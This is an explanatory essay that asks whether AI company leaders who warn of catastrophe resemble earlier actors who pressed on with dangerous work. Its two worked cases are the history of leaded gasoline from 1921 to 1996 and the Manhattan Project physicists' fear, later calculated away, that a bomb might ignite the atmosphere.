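# Going ahead with work believed dangerous: historical cases and the comparison with AI company leaders

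## The question and the terms it needs

The leaders of several frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they continue to build it. Over the past century, other companies and scientists have also continued work that someone among them thought dangerous. They include the makers of leaded gasoline, the physicists of the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb), cigarette and oil companies, virologists who altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, and Facebook, the owner of Instagram. People disagree about how much these cases explain about the AI companies, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

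The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, remarked in May 2023 that it was odd for executives to ask for tighter regulation of a technology that many of them were racing to build. The warnings have since grown blunter. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported statements by three researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, one of whom put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model in November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), but neither the company nor its rivals have stopped building AI.

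Many critics think the proper response is obvious. One article in the magazine Current Affairs is titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Others draw historical comparisons. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, likens AI companies to tobacco companies and argues that they knowingly mislead the public. At least one AI executive has also made the tobacco comparison, as a warning to the industry. Time's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* compares those leaders to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

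People who want AI built faster use the same history. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as part of a race they think all humanity could lose. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Since writers use the Manhattan Project both as a warning and as a model to follow, citing it proves little unless they specify which feature of it matters.

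### Belief, statement, conduct and harm

The usual charge in such cases, "They knew, and they did it anyway," combines four separate things. A person's private risk belief is what they thought about a danger at the time, whether or not they said so publicly. The public statement is what they told outsiders. Conduct is what they then did, such as carrying on, slowing down, adding a safeguard or quitting. The harm is what followed, which may have little to do with the other three.

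An invented case shows how continuing with work that may be dangerous differs from concealing the danger. Mara owns a company that makes a wood preservative. After reading a study on rats, she thinks there is a one in five chance that it damages the kidneys of the carpenters who brush it on. Suppose she prints that estimate on every tin, sends the study to the regulator and keeps selling. She has continued without concealing anything. Now suppose instead that she locks the study in a drawer and tells customers that nobody has found a problem. She has concealed the danger, even though she thinks the preservative is probably harmless. Her belief and her decision to sell are the same in both versions, and only what she tells people differs. If her estimate is sound, there is a four in five chance that no carpenter falls ill, but in the second version she would still have been dishonest.

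Concealment means denying a danger or telling the public less about it than one believes. It is separate from continuing the work. The belief-conduct gap is the difference between what someone's risk belief seems to require and what that person did. The definition includes "seems" because an outsider who sees a gap may not know the person's reasons. Mara has a gap in both versions if one thinks a one in five chance of kidney damage should take a product off the shelves. Someone who thinks informed carpenters may choose for themselves will see no gap in the first version.

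Harm alone is poor evidence of any gap. A competitor who had sincerely concluded that the preservative was safe might still injure hundreds of people, and that would be an error, perhaps a negligent one. Some of the precedents cited in the AI debate may be of this sort. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online essay critical of the AI companies, mentions Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 by one of his own experimental engines. His death shows that an expert can be killed by his own work, but not how likely he thought that was on the day.

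People can also overstate or understate their beliefs in public. Critics often accuse AI executives of exaggerating their fears. Jacob Coxon, the only one of the three Anthropic researchers who had just resigned, claimed the opposite. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express more fear in private. If Coxon is right, this is a mild form of concealment, but his claim is one person's account of unnamed colleagues. Public statements alone cannot show whether he or the critics are right.

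### Why someone might go on

At least six explanations of a belief-conduct gap are available, and more than one can be true of the same person.

The belief may be weaker than it looks. A warning that something "could" happen fits a chance of one in two or one in a million, and the warning may also serve another purpose. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) points out that talk of extinction advertises the power of the product. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that such talk draws attention away from harm already under way. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed, and that over half of 1,580 AI researchers in a 2024 survey, most of them academics, put the chance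 of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. The 2013 record is better evidence of sincerity than the survey, because Amodei had no AI company to promote then, but it doesn't show how strong the belief is now.

The person may instead have accepted the danger for the sake of a benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the right choices can make the risks very small and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. On that view, the gap is only apparent. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the premise is wrong, because getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A further problem is that most of the people who would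 bear the risk are not the ones accepting it.

The race argument is the claim that stopping would not help because a rival would do the same work, perhaps less safely. Under this argument, the belief that the work is dangerous becomes a reason to continue it. That makes the argument unusually hard to test from outside, because a frightened person and an ambitious one would both use it and keep building.

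Sometimes the people who believed the work was dangerous were not the ones who decided whether to go ahead. Alexander retells a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, but by his account the company's president kept returning to how to raise money and how to win. In an organisation like that, one person can clearly warn of the danger and another can decide to go ahead, without either acting against their own beliefs.

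Self-deception under incentive is a further case, in which a person has good reason to see the danger but a stronger financial incentive not to, and becomes sincerely unworried. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of British American Tobacco, describes staff who resented the public debate over smoking and believed that mere "views" had come to be accepted as facts. Someone deceiving themselves in this way believes what they say, so there may be no concealment to find.

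Finally, people pass responsibility to someone else. This is one form of what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to what they are doing. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes subordinates who leave the consequences to whoever gave the order, and large enterprises in which each worker attends to a small task that seems harmless. White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, looked for forms of moral disengagement in the internal documents and public statements of the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silicosis-producing industries. Each industry used all but one of the forms on their list. The study covered only industries whose products or methods were harmful, so it cannot show how often harmless firms talk the same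 way.

### How the race argument works, and where it breaks

Of the six, the race argument has the longest philosophical history. Glover (1975), a British philosopher, examined its everyday form, "if I don't do it, someone else will". He observed that most people are reluctant to take it seriously in concrete cases, yet find it very hard to rebut if they judge actions only by their consequences. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* links the argument's appeal to self-interest, since we mostly hear it from people who stand to gain by doing the thing in question. This is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it doesn't make it false.

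Whether fear of catastrophe is a reason to stay in the AI race or to leave it depends on how rivals would respond, as some invented figures show. Suppose the head of an AI company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her firm stays, and at 12% if it leaves and less careful rivals carry on. Staying lowers the risk, so the more she fears catastrophe, the more reason she has to stay. But suppose her leaving would create a one in four chance that the rivals stop too, and that the risk would then fall to 1%. The risk if she leaves is now three quarters of 12% plus one quarter of 1%, or 9.25%. That is lower than the 10% risk of staying, so she ought to leave.

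Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this point about states in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that no actor is certain to race, and that one side's restraint makes the other substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its opponent would race regardless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a leading and a lagging state. In the model, a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, and moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. A firm that leaves a market may have less influence on its competitors than one government has on another. Still, anyone who makes the race argument should estimate what rivals would do, and historians can look for evidence of whether people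 made such an estimate at the time.

### Three kinds of danger

"Dangerous" covers at least three situations, which leave very different kinds of evidence. In the first, a product steadily harms the people who use it or live near it, as leaded gasoline and cigarettes did. The resulting illnesses can be counted, so a company can base its private belief on its own studies, and outsiders can later check what those studies found. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, compares AI to tobacco in this sense, with Florida suing OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI settling claims against it.

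A small chance of a single disaster has to be estimated differently. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried for a time that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They had no earlier cases from which to judge how likely that was, so they had to calculate it. Survival is also weak evidence about whether the worry was reasonable, because survival is almost as likely when the chance of disaster is one in a hundred as when it is one in a billion.

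Harm can also come from later use by others. A scientist who builds a bomb or publishes a method for altering a virus may be safe in the laboratory but worried about how a general or a terrorist might use the work. The scientist's belief that the work is dangerous is then partly a belief about other people, and the scientist can more easily pass on responsibility because someone else really will make the final decision.

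AI companies face all three dangers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* lists loss of control over AI systems separately from their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and the lawsuits concern harm to ordinary users. A precedent that fits one of these dangers may therefore fit the others badly. For example, cigarette companies could count deaths from smoking, but no comparable data exist for the loss of a civilisation.

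### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each case: who believed the work was dangerous, how strongly they believed it, what evidence they relied on, what they told outsiders, and what they changed.

"Who" needs a name or at least a job title, because "Exxon knew" or "the physicists feared" can hide the fact that one employee wrote a memo and another made the decision. "How strongly" needs a number where there is one and the original wording where there isn't. Evidence matters because someone with a hunch and someone with a ten-year study can write the same sentence in a letter. It also matters because of the burden of proof, the rule for whether makers must show safety or critics must show harm. One worrying rat study is enough to keep Mara's preservative off the market if she must prove it safe before she sells it, but the same study may count for nothing if the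 carpenters must prove it harmful.

Finding out what people told outsiders, and whether they believed it, requires comparing their public and private statements. The best source is usually a contemporaneous document, meaning a memo, letter, minute or report from the time of the decision. Many of these are public only because of discovery, the legal process that forces a party to a lawsuit to hand over internal documents. Retrospective testimony, an account given later in a memoir, interview, hearing or trial, can supply reasons that nobody wrote down, but the witness by then knows how things turned out and may have a reputation to protect. Hedley's story about OpenAI is testimony of this kind. Missing documents are limited evidence because, as Bandura notes, people in authority often arrange not to be told.

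These sources can sometimes distinguish between the explanations. Private papers should sound calmer than the public warnings if the belief was weak, and more worried if it was concealed. Someone who accepted a danger for a benefit, or because of a rival, may have written down the reasoning beforehand, and that record is stronger evidence if its date is right. Self-deception is the hardest to detect because the private papers sound calm in that case too, and the clue, if there is one, is that nobody commissioned a study.

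Asking what people changed helps avoid treating every case as a choice between stopping and going on regardless. People also delay, add warnings, move the work into stronger containment, or resign. A counter-case is one in which people who believed their work dangerous stopped, delayed or refused it. Counter-cases are less famous because historians, lawyers and journalists tend to start from a disaster or a scandal and work back to the people who saw it coming. Choosing cases because they ended in harm or notoriety is selection on the outcome. It would leave out Mara's case if her preservative turned out to be harmless, which has a four in five chance of happening. This selection makes warnings look more reliable, and those who ignored them more foolish, than they would in a fair sample of everything that ever worried its makers.

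## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 1996

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel with a little tetraethyl lead added, an oily liquid that prevents an engine fault called knock. General Motors (GM) discovered the effect in December 1921 and began selling the fuel in February 1923. Most American cars ran on it for about half a century, and it stayed legal on US roads until 1996. The historian William Kovarik argues in *Ethyl* (2005) that the makers ignored early warnings and lied about safer alternatives. In *A century of tragedy*, published in The Conversation, he writes that the industry knew about the health risks and sold the fuel anyway. The companies certainly knew that the concentrated fluid was killing their workers, but it is harder to show that they believed the exhaust would harm the public.

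### Knock, lead and alcohol

A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of each gallon. But with the gasoline of the 1920s, high pressure could make the mixture burn sixty or seventy times faster than normal, which caused a knocking sound and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, thought that cars used only about 5% of the energy in their fuel and that eliminating knock would eventually double their mileage.

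His team, led by the engineer Thomas Midgley, tried one additive after another. Iodine worked at about 3% of the fuel and aniline at 2%, but neither was available in large enough quantities. Tetraethyl lead worked at about one part in 1,300. But it left deposits on the spark plugs, so the team added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust.

Ethyl alcohol also stopped knock, at 10 to 20% of the blend, and Midgley called it "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 internal memo. But adding lead cost only a penny a gallon, and GM could control its sale. GM patented the use of tetraethyl lead in gasoline, Standard Oil of New Jersey held a patent on a way of making it, and in 1924 the two formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation. No company could have controlled the market for alcohol blends in the same way, because drivers in some two dozen other countries were already using them.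 Midgley calculated in 1923 that lead could bring in about $36 million a year. According to an internal history written in 1936 at DuPont, the chemical company that made much of the additive, GM had a motive besides profit: it wanted high-compression engines on the road before the oil ran out, because they could switch to alcohol more easily.

### Warnings and deaths

Several scientists objected before leaded gasoline went on sale. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years, wrote to Midgley that it was "a creeping and malicious poison" and had killed a colleague. In October 1922, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a laboratory director at the US Public Health Service warned his superiors of a serious menace to public health. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who headed the service, raised the question with DuPont's chairman. Midgley replied on 30 December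 that the companies had given the matter "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been taken." Sales began about a month later. Midgley had lead poisoning himself by then, and early in 1923 he took a long break in Florida to recover.

In correspondence dating back to March 1922, GM asked Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gases, to study the danger. He wanted more independence than GM offered, and by his account the company then dropped the matter. GM turned to the federal Bureau of Mines, which exposed animals to exhaust under a contract that gave GM control over the results and the timing of their release.

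Concentrated tetraethyl lead passes through the skin and gives off a poisonous vapour, and workers in the early factories emptied open vessels with shovels. Seven workers died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's plant in New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. In September 1924, DuPont engineers visited a new Standard Oil unit at Bayway, New Jersey, and judged its precautions "grossly inadequate". In October, five Bayway workers died within a week. Some of the victims had become violent, others had snatched at imaginary insects, and a supervisor suggested that they had gone insane from working too hard.

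On 30 October Midgley met reporters at Standard Oil's headquarters. He poured a clear liquid over his hands, dried them with a handkerchief and sniffed at a bottle for a minute, insisting that a short exposure to the fumes could not cause poisonings like those at Bayway. He blamed workers who had not followed instructions. When reporters pressed him, he admitted that there had been two deaths at Dayton and that more than fifty men were under observation. The demonstration was misleading because the workers had breathed the vapour day after day, though his claim about brief exposure may have been true. The next day the Bureau of Mines reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept its animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not collect.

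### The conference of May 1925

The companies suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming opened a one-day conference in Washington. He had no legal power to ban the fuel. The verbatim record is in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925).

The makers were fairly frank about the dangers in the factories. DuPont's representative admitted deaths and said that a redesigned plant had since made some 50,000 pounds of the fluid without poisoning anyone. Midgley now called tetraethyl lead "treacherous", because the usual signs of lead poisoning appeared only after a man was seriously ill. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who had been monitoring the Dayton workers, reported that 18 of about 100 men had shown symptoms since August. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought this rate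 was high for any lead trade, but he believed that careful manufacturers could make the work reasonably safe. He worried more about garages and exhaust, because nobody could supervise the people breathing the dust.

Henderson used measurements of carbon monoxide in New York traffic to make a rough estimate that a man on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours, and a garage worker much more. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that treating all American gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. By 1973, the annual amount was about 200,000 tons, according to Kovarik's figures.

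Hamilton said she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even inside a factory. She urged the chemists to find something else, as British chemists had done during the war. A varnish used on Britain's fighter planes had killed 12 workers, and under questioning in Parliament the government had its chemists find a substitute. According to an unpublished memoir by a GM researcher, she also called Kettering a murderer in the hallway and told him that thousands of things would be better than lead. Kettering offered her twice her salary if she could name one.

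Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He argued that civilisation depended on oil, that supplies were limited, and that a few cubic centimetres of lead could make each gallon go 50% further. He said it would be a blunder to give up the additive because some laboratory animals had died, and that the decision must rest on "not fears but facts". Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, replied that the additive had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed.

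### The committee's study

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who were to use only public money and report by January if they could. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) explains that this deadline left no time to follow newly exposed people, so the investigators went to south-western Ohio, where some drivers had been using the fuel since 1923.

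Doctors examined 252 men. Thirty-six drove cars that ran on ordinary gasoline and 77 drove cars that ran on leaded. Another 21 worked in garages or handled ordinary gasoline, and 57 did the same work with leaded gasoline. The last 61 worked around lead dust in industry and were included to show that the tests could detect lead absorption. The doctors looked for lead in the men's faeces, changes in their red blood cells and weakness in their wrists and fingers. They found some altered blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning from the gasoline, and the committee saw "no good grounds" for a ban.

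A study of this size could easily have missed a real danger. If the fuel had made one garage worker in a hundred recognisably ill within two years, a study of 57 men would still have had a 56% chance of finding no cases. The study also included no women or children, and nobody with more than a few years' exposure. The committee warned in its report that wider use might create a greater hazard, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Sales resumed, but independent research nearly stopped for forty years.

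### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's answer

At the conference Kehoe had set out the principle that governed those forty years. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, the companies would stop distributing the fuel "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard so useful a product on the basis of opinions. Aub, by contrast, wanted someone to prove first that lead scattered so widely was not poisonous.

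Kehoe's rule, that the fuel could stay on sale until proven dangerous, works only if somebody independent is looking for the harm. There is a case for the rule, since Americans already accepted lead in paint and batteries, and few new products would reach the market if a plausible fear were enough to stop them. But the companies with the most to lose from a good study were paying for most of the research, and sales could continue as long as no study proved harm. Kehoe himself was simultaneously a professor in Cincinnati, director of a laboratory named after Kettering, and Ethyl's medical director. Tobacco companies later used industry-funded doubt more aggressively. In 1959, a committee considering whether to allow a third more tetraethyl lead in each gallon prepared by reading the 1925 proceedings, according to its report to the U.S. Public Health Service (1959).

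Kehoe also had a scientific argument that finding lead in an ordinary person did not prove harm. He held that people had always absorbed lead from food and water, that the body excreted it about as fast as it came in, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

The weak point was Kehoe's idea of how much lead an ordinary person carried, which had already caused problems in 1925. He had found about as much lead in untreated guinea pigs as in those treated with leaded gasoline, because somebody had stored old cans of the fluid in the same room. He had also found lead in men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded gasoline. Edsall and Aub, who had found no lead in most people's excretions, thought he had made an error or overlooked some exposure. Kehoe came to see such results as evidence that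 lead was a normal part of life.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he could see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for a natural background. In 1965 he published his conclusion that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times its natural amount of lead. "Typical" levels in people were therefore not natural, and a study that compared a garage worker with a typical city dweller was comparing two contaminated people. Patterson called Kehoe's threshold an opinion without evidence. His finding removed the main reason for assuming that typical levels were safe, though it did not by itself prove that they caused disease.

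Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and thought it woefully ignorant. He recommended printing it anyway, so that others could demolish its conclusions. Patterson lost research funding, but later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediment supported his conclusions.

### The phase-out and the damage

Leaded gasoline was phased out partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers planned to use to meet the deep cuts in exhaust pollution required by the Clean Air Act of 1970. Regulators also acted on health grounds. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe drafting the first health-based limit on lead in gasoline, which the Environmental Protection Agency issued in December 1973. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw the rules out. In 1976 the full appeals court restored them,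 holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The decision reversed Kehoe's rule after half a century. The agency cut the permitted lead almost to nothing by 1986, and the ban for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, at the end of a campaign led by the United Nations.

In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. That was far below Kehoe's threshold but nearly five times the level at which US health authorities now recommend follow-up. By 1996 the average had fallen to 3.6.

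McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the IQ loss from this exposure. They started from blood tests of 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when no such surveys existed, they predicted blood lead from annual sales of leaded gasoline, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They sorted the population into seven bands of exposure and multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that earlier research had linked to it. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points in total, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. These estimates rely on predicted lead levels for the years before 1976 and include lead from paint and pipes, although gasoline was the main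 source for most of the period.

### What the makers knew

The makers clearly knew of the danger to workers. DuPont's engineers had seen the conditions at Bayway a month before the deaths, and Midgley had been ill himself. The companies did act on the danger, though late. They enclosed the machinery, issued gas masks and withdrew the cans of concentrated fluid that garage men had been pouring by hand.

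The evidence that the industry concealed alternatives to tetraethyl lead is strong but uneven. In April 1925 Midgley told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent knock, although he had written about alcohol and benzene (then called benzol) three years earlier. Kovarik says that the industry repeated this falsehood at the May conference. The U.S. Public Health Service record of the conference is less clear-cut, because it shows Kettering and Howard playing down the alternatives but not hiding them. Kettering mentioned that alcohols prevented knock, though he said that ordinary gasoline could not match them. Howard volunteered that benzol blends had made up 70% of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923.

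The private evidence mostly shows that the men behind leaded gasoline were confident it would not harm the public. Howard recalled in 1960 that Midgley had pointed out early on that everybody was exposed to lead anyway, and that this had seemed to settle the matter. Howard was an interested party recalling events long afterwards, but Kehoe wrote his scornful comments on Patterson's paper at the time, for an editor, and they match what he told the Senate in 1966. Kettering said years later that the directors had been "very much afraid" after Bayway, but by his account they were afraid of what would happen to them.

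The companies had heard credible people predict that leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public, but it is too strong to say they knew it would. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson warned in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. The companies could have paid for a long study by scientists they did not control, and Henderson had been willing to start one in 1922. Kehoe's promise to stop once someone had shown a hazard barely constrained them as long as they could dispute each finding. DuPont eventually gave up CFCs, the refrigerant gases Midgley later developed, but in 1974 it sided with Ethyl in the court fight to keep lead in gasoline.

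## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

In 1942 some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat would start a nuclear reaction in the air, which would spread around the world and kill everyone. The physicists began checking this fear almost at once, and those who did the checking seem to have dropped it well before the bomb was tested in 1945. The makers of leaded gasoline, by contrast, never paid for the independent study that might have found harm. Even so, the bomb episode has become a stock example of scientists gambling with the planet, and an OpenAI researcher used it that way in 2026.

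### Teller's question

The atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Light nuclei can release energy by the opposite process, fusion. They are positively charged and repel one another, so they usually fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which in practice requires extreme heat. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer met at Berkeley with a group of about eight physicists, who hoped that the heat of a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air.

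Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, described Oppenheimer's reaction in a 1991 interview (transcript in Horgan, 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Oppenheimer called ignition of the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton met him at the station and drove him to a holiday house on a lake in Michigan to talk it over. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

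Bethe had meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back. Compton, however, wrote in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer agreed that they needed more experiments. Both accounts could be accurate, because Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations.

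At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a theorist whom Bethe considered a very good calculator. The laboratory's official history, written in 1946 and 1947 and released in 1961 (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, *Manhattan District History*), describes an early calculation. The physicists assumed the most energetic reaction and the highest reaction rate that theory allowed. Even at about 35 billion degrees, about a hundred times the temperature they expected in burning deuterium, the nitrogen reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. A fission bomb would be cooler than burning deuterium. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the atmosphere, and turned to what they considered more immediate dangers, such as radioactive poisoning of the air in a nuclear war.

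German physicists faced the related question of whether fission itself might continue without limit. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star. But Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for largely logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, so this is not good evidence that the Nazis stopped because of a fear that the Americans set aside.

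### Jokes and a fright at Trinity

The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe thought a few people might have accepted, but he understood the offer as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the device meant to start the chain reaction.

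James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior overseers, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. The flash was much bigger and lasted much longer than he had expected. "My instantaneous reaction was that something had gone wrong," he wrote. He also mentioned that people had been joking about the atmosphere igniting a few minutes earlier.

Neither story is good evidence that the project's leaders thought they were taking a serious risk. People joke about dangers whether or not they believe in them. Conant was a chemist and an administrator who had not done the calculations, and his brief terror at the first nuclear explosion is little evidence of what he had believed beforehand. It does suggest that the idea was still circulating at the test site three years after Bethe thought he had ruled it out.

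The question arose again in early 1946, when the US military was preparing to explode a bomb underwater. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who specialised in high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the water might ignite. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He feared even more that the public would later learn how flimsy the evidence of safety had been and turn against science altogether. Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, though it is unclear whether it changed anything. Two days later, on 15 March, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Bethe's article "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", which openly discussed a question the physicists had kept secret before the Trinity test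 eight months earlier.

### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the problem in a classified report dated 14 August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602. They compared how fast fusion heats a region of air with how fast radiation cools it. If the heating is faster, the region can ignite the air around it and the reaction may spread; otherwise the reaction dies out.

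They considered nitrogen the most dangerous ingredient because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and release up to 17.7 MeV. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.

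Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They set the reaction's cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, at 2 barns (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This is roughly the full physical size of the nuclei, so it amounted to assuming that all nuclei that touched would fuse. They also repeated the calculation with a lower rate for slow collisions, in which electric repulsion usually keeps nuclei apart. In both versions they assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less.

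Readers can check the heating rate by hand. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 1 MeV, their average relative speed is about 6 × 10⁸ centimetres per second. Multiplying this density and speed by the cross section gives about 47,000 reactions per second for each nucleus. Two nuclei share the energy of each reaction, so each gains about 0.42 MeV per microsecond. This gain rises with the square root of the temperature, to about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at a temperature of 10 MeV.

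The main energy loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. The X-rays escape because air at this density is transparent to them. The loss would be enormous if the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, but heavy nuclei are slow to pass their energy to light electrons, so the electrons stay cooler and radiate less.

Even so, the loss was greater than the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which the report calls the safety factor, was large at low temperatures but fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, where each nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose about 2.1. The report describes this as "disquieting", but the figure applied to an exaggerated reaction at more than a hundred billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to a few million. If the true cross section were 1 barn, the factor would double to 3.2.

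Even heating a small region of air to 10 MeV would not ignite the atmosphere, because the alpha particles would escape before sharing their energy with the nitrogen. They were expected to travel about 57 metres, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated how much bomb material it would take to heat a sphere of air with that radius.

The sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and contains roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the average nucleus has one and a half times that energy, or 15 MeV, which makes 6 × 10³² MeV in total. The introductory lectures at Los Alamos, written up by E. U. Condon, put the energy of one fission at about 170 MeV, or 4.4 × 10²⁶ MeV per kilogram of uranium-235. Heating the nuclei would therefore take about 1,400 tonnes of uranium-235, even if every uranium nucleus split and all the energy went into the air. Heating the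 electrons would take more. The authors thought at most 1% of the energy would be available for heating, which raises the requirement to about 140,000 tonnes. Trinity, at 20 kilotons, fissioned about one kilogram.

The report also covered a less demanding case, in which the nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen. These heavier products would stop within about 7 metres, so the sphere would be some 540 times smaller. By the same arithmetic, it would still take about 260 tonnes of fissioned uranium at 1% efficiency. This reaction also releases less energy than the one that makes magnesium, so its safety factor is higher.

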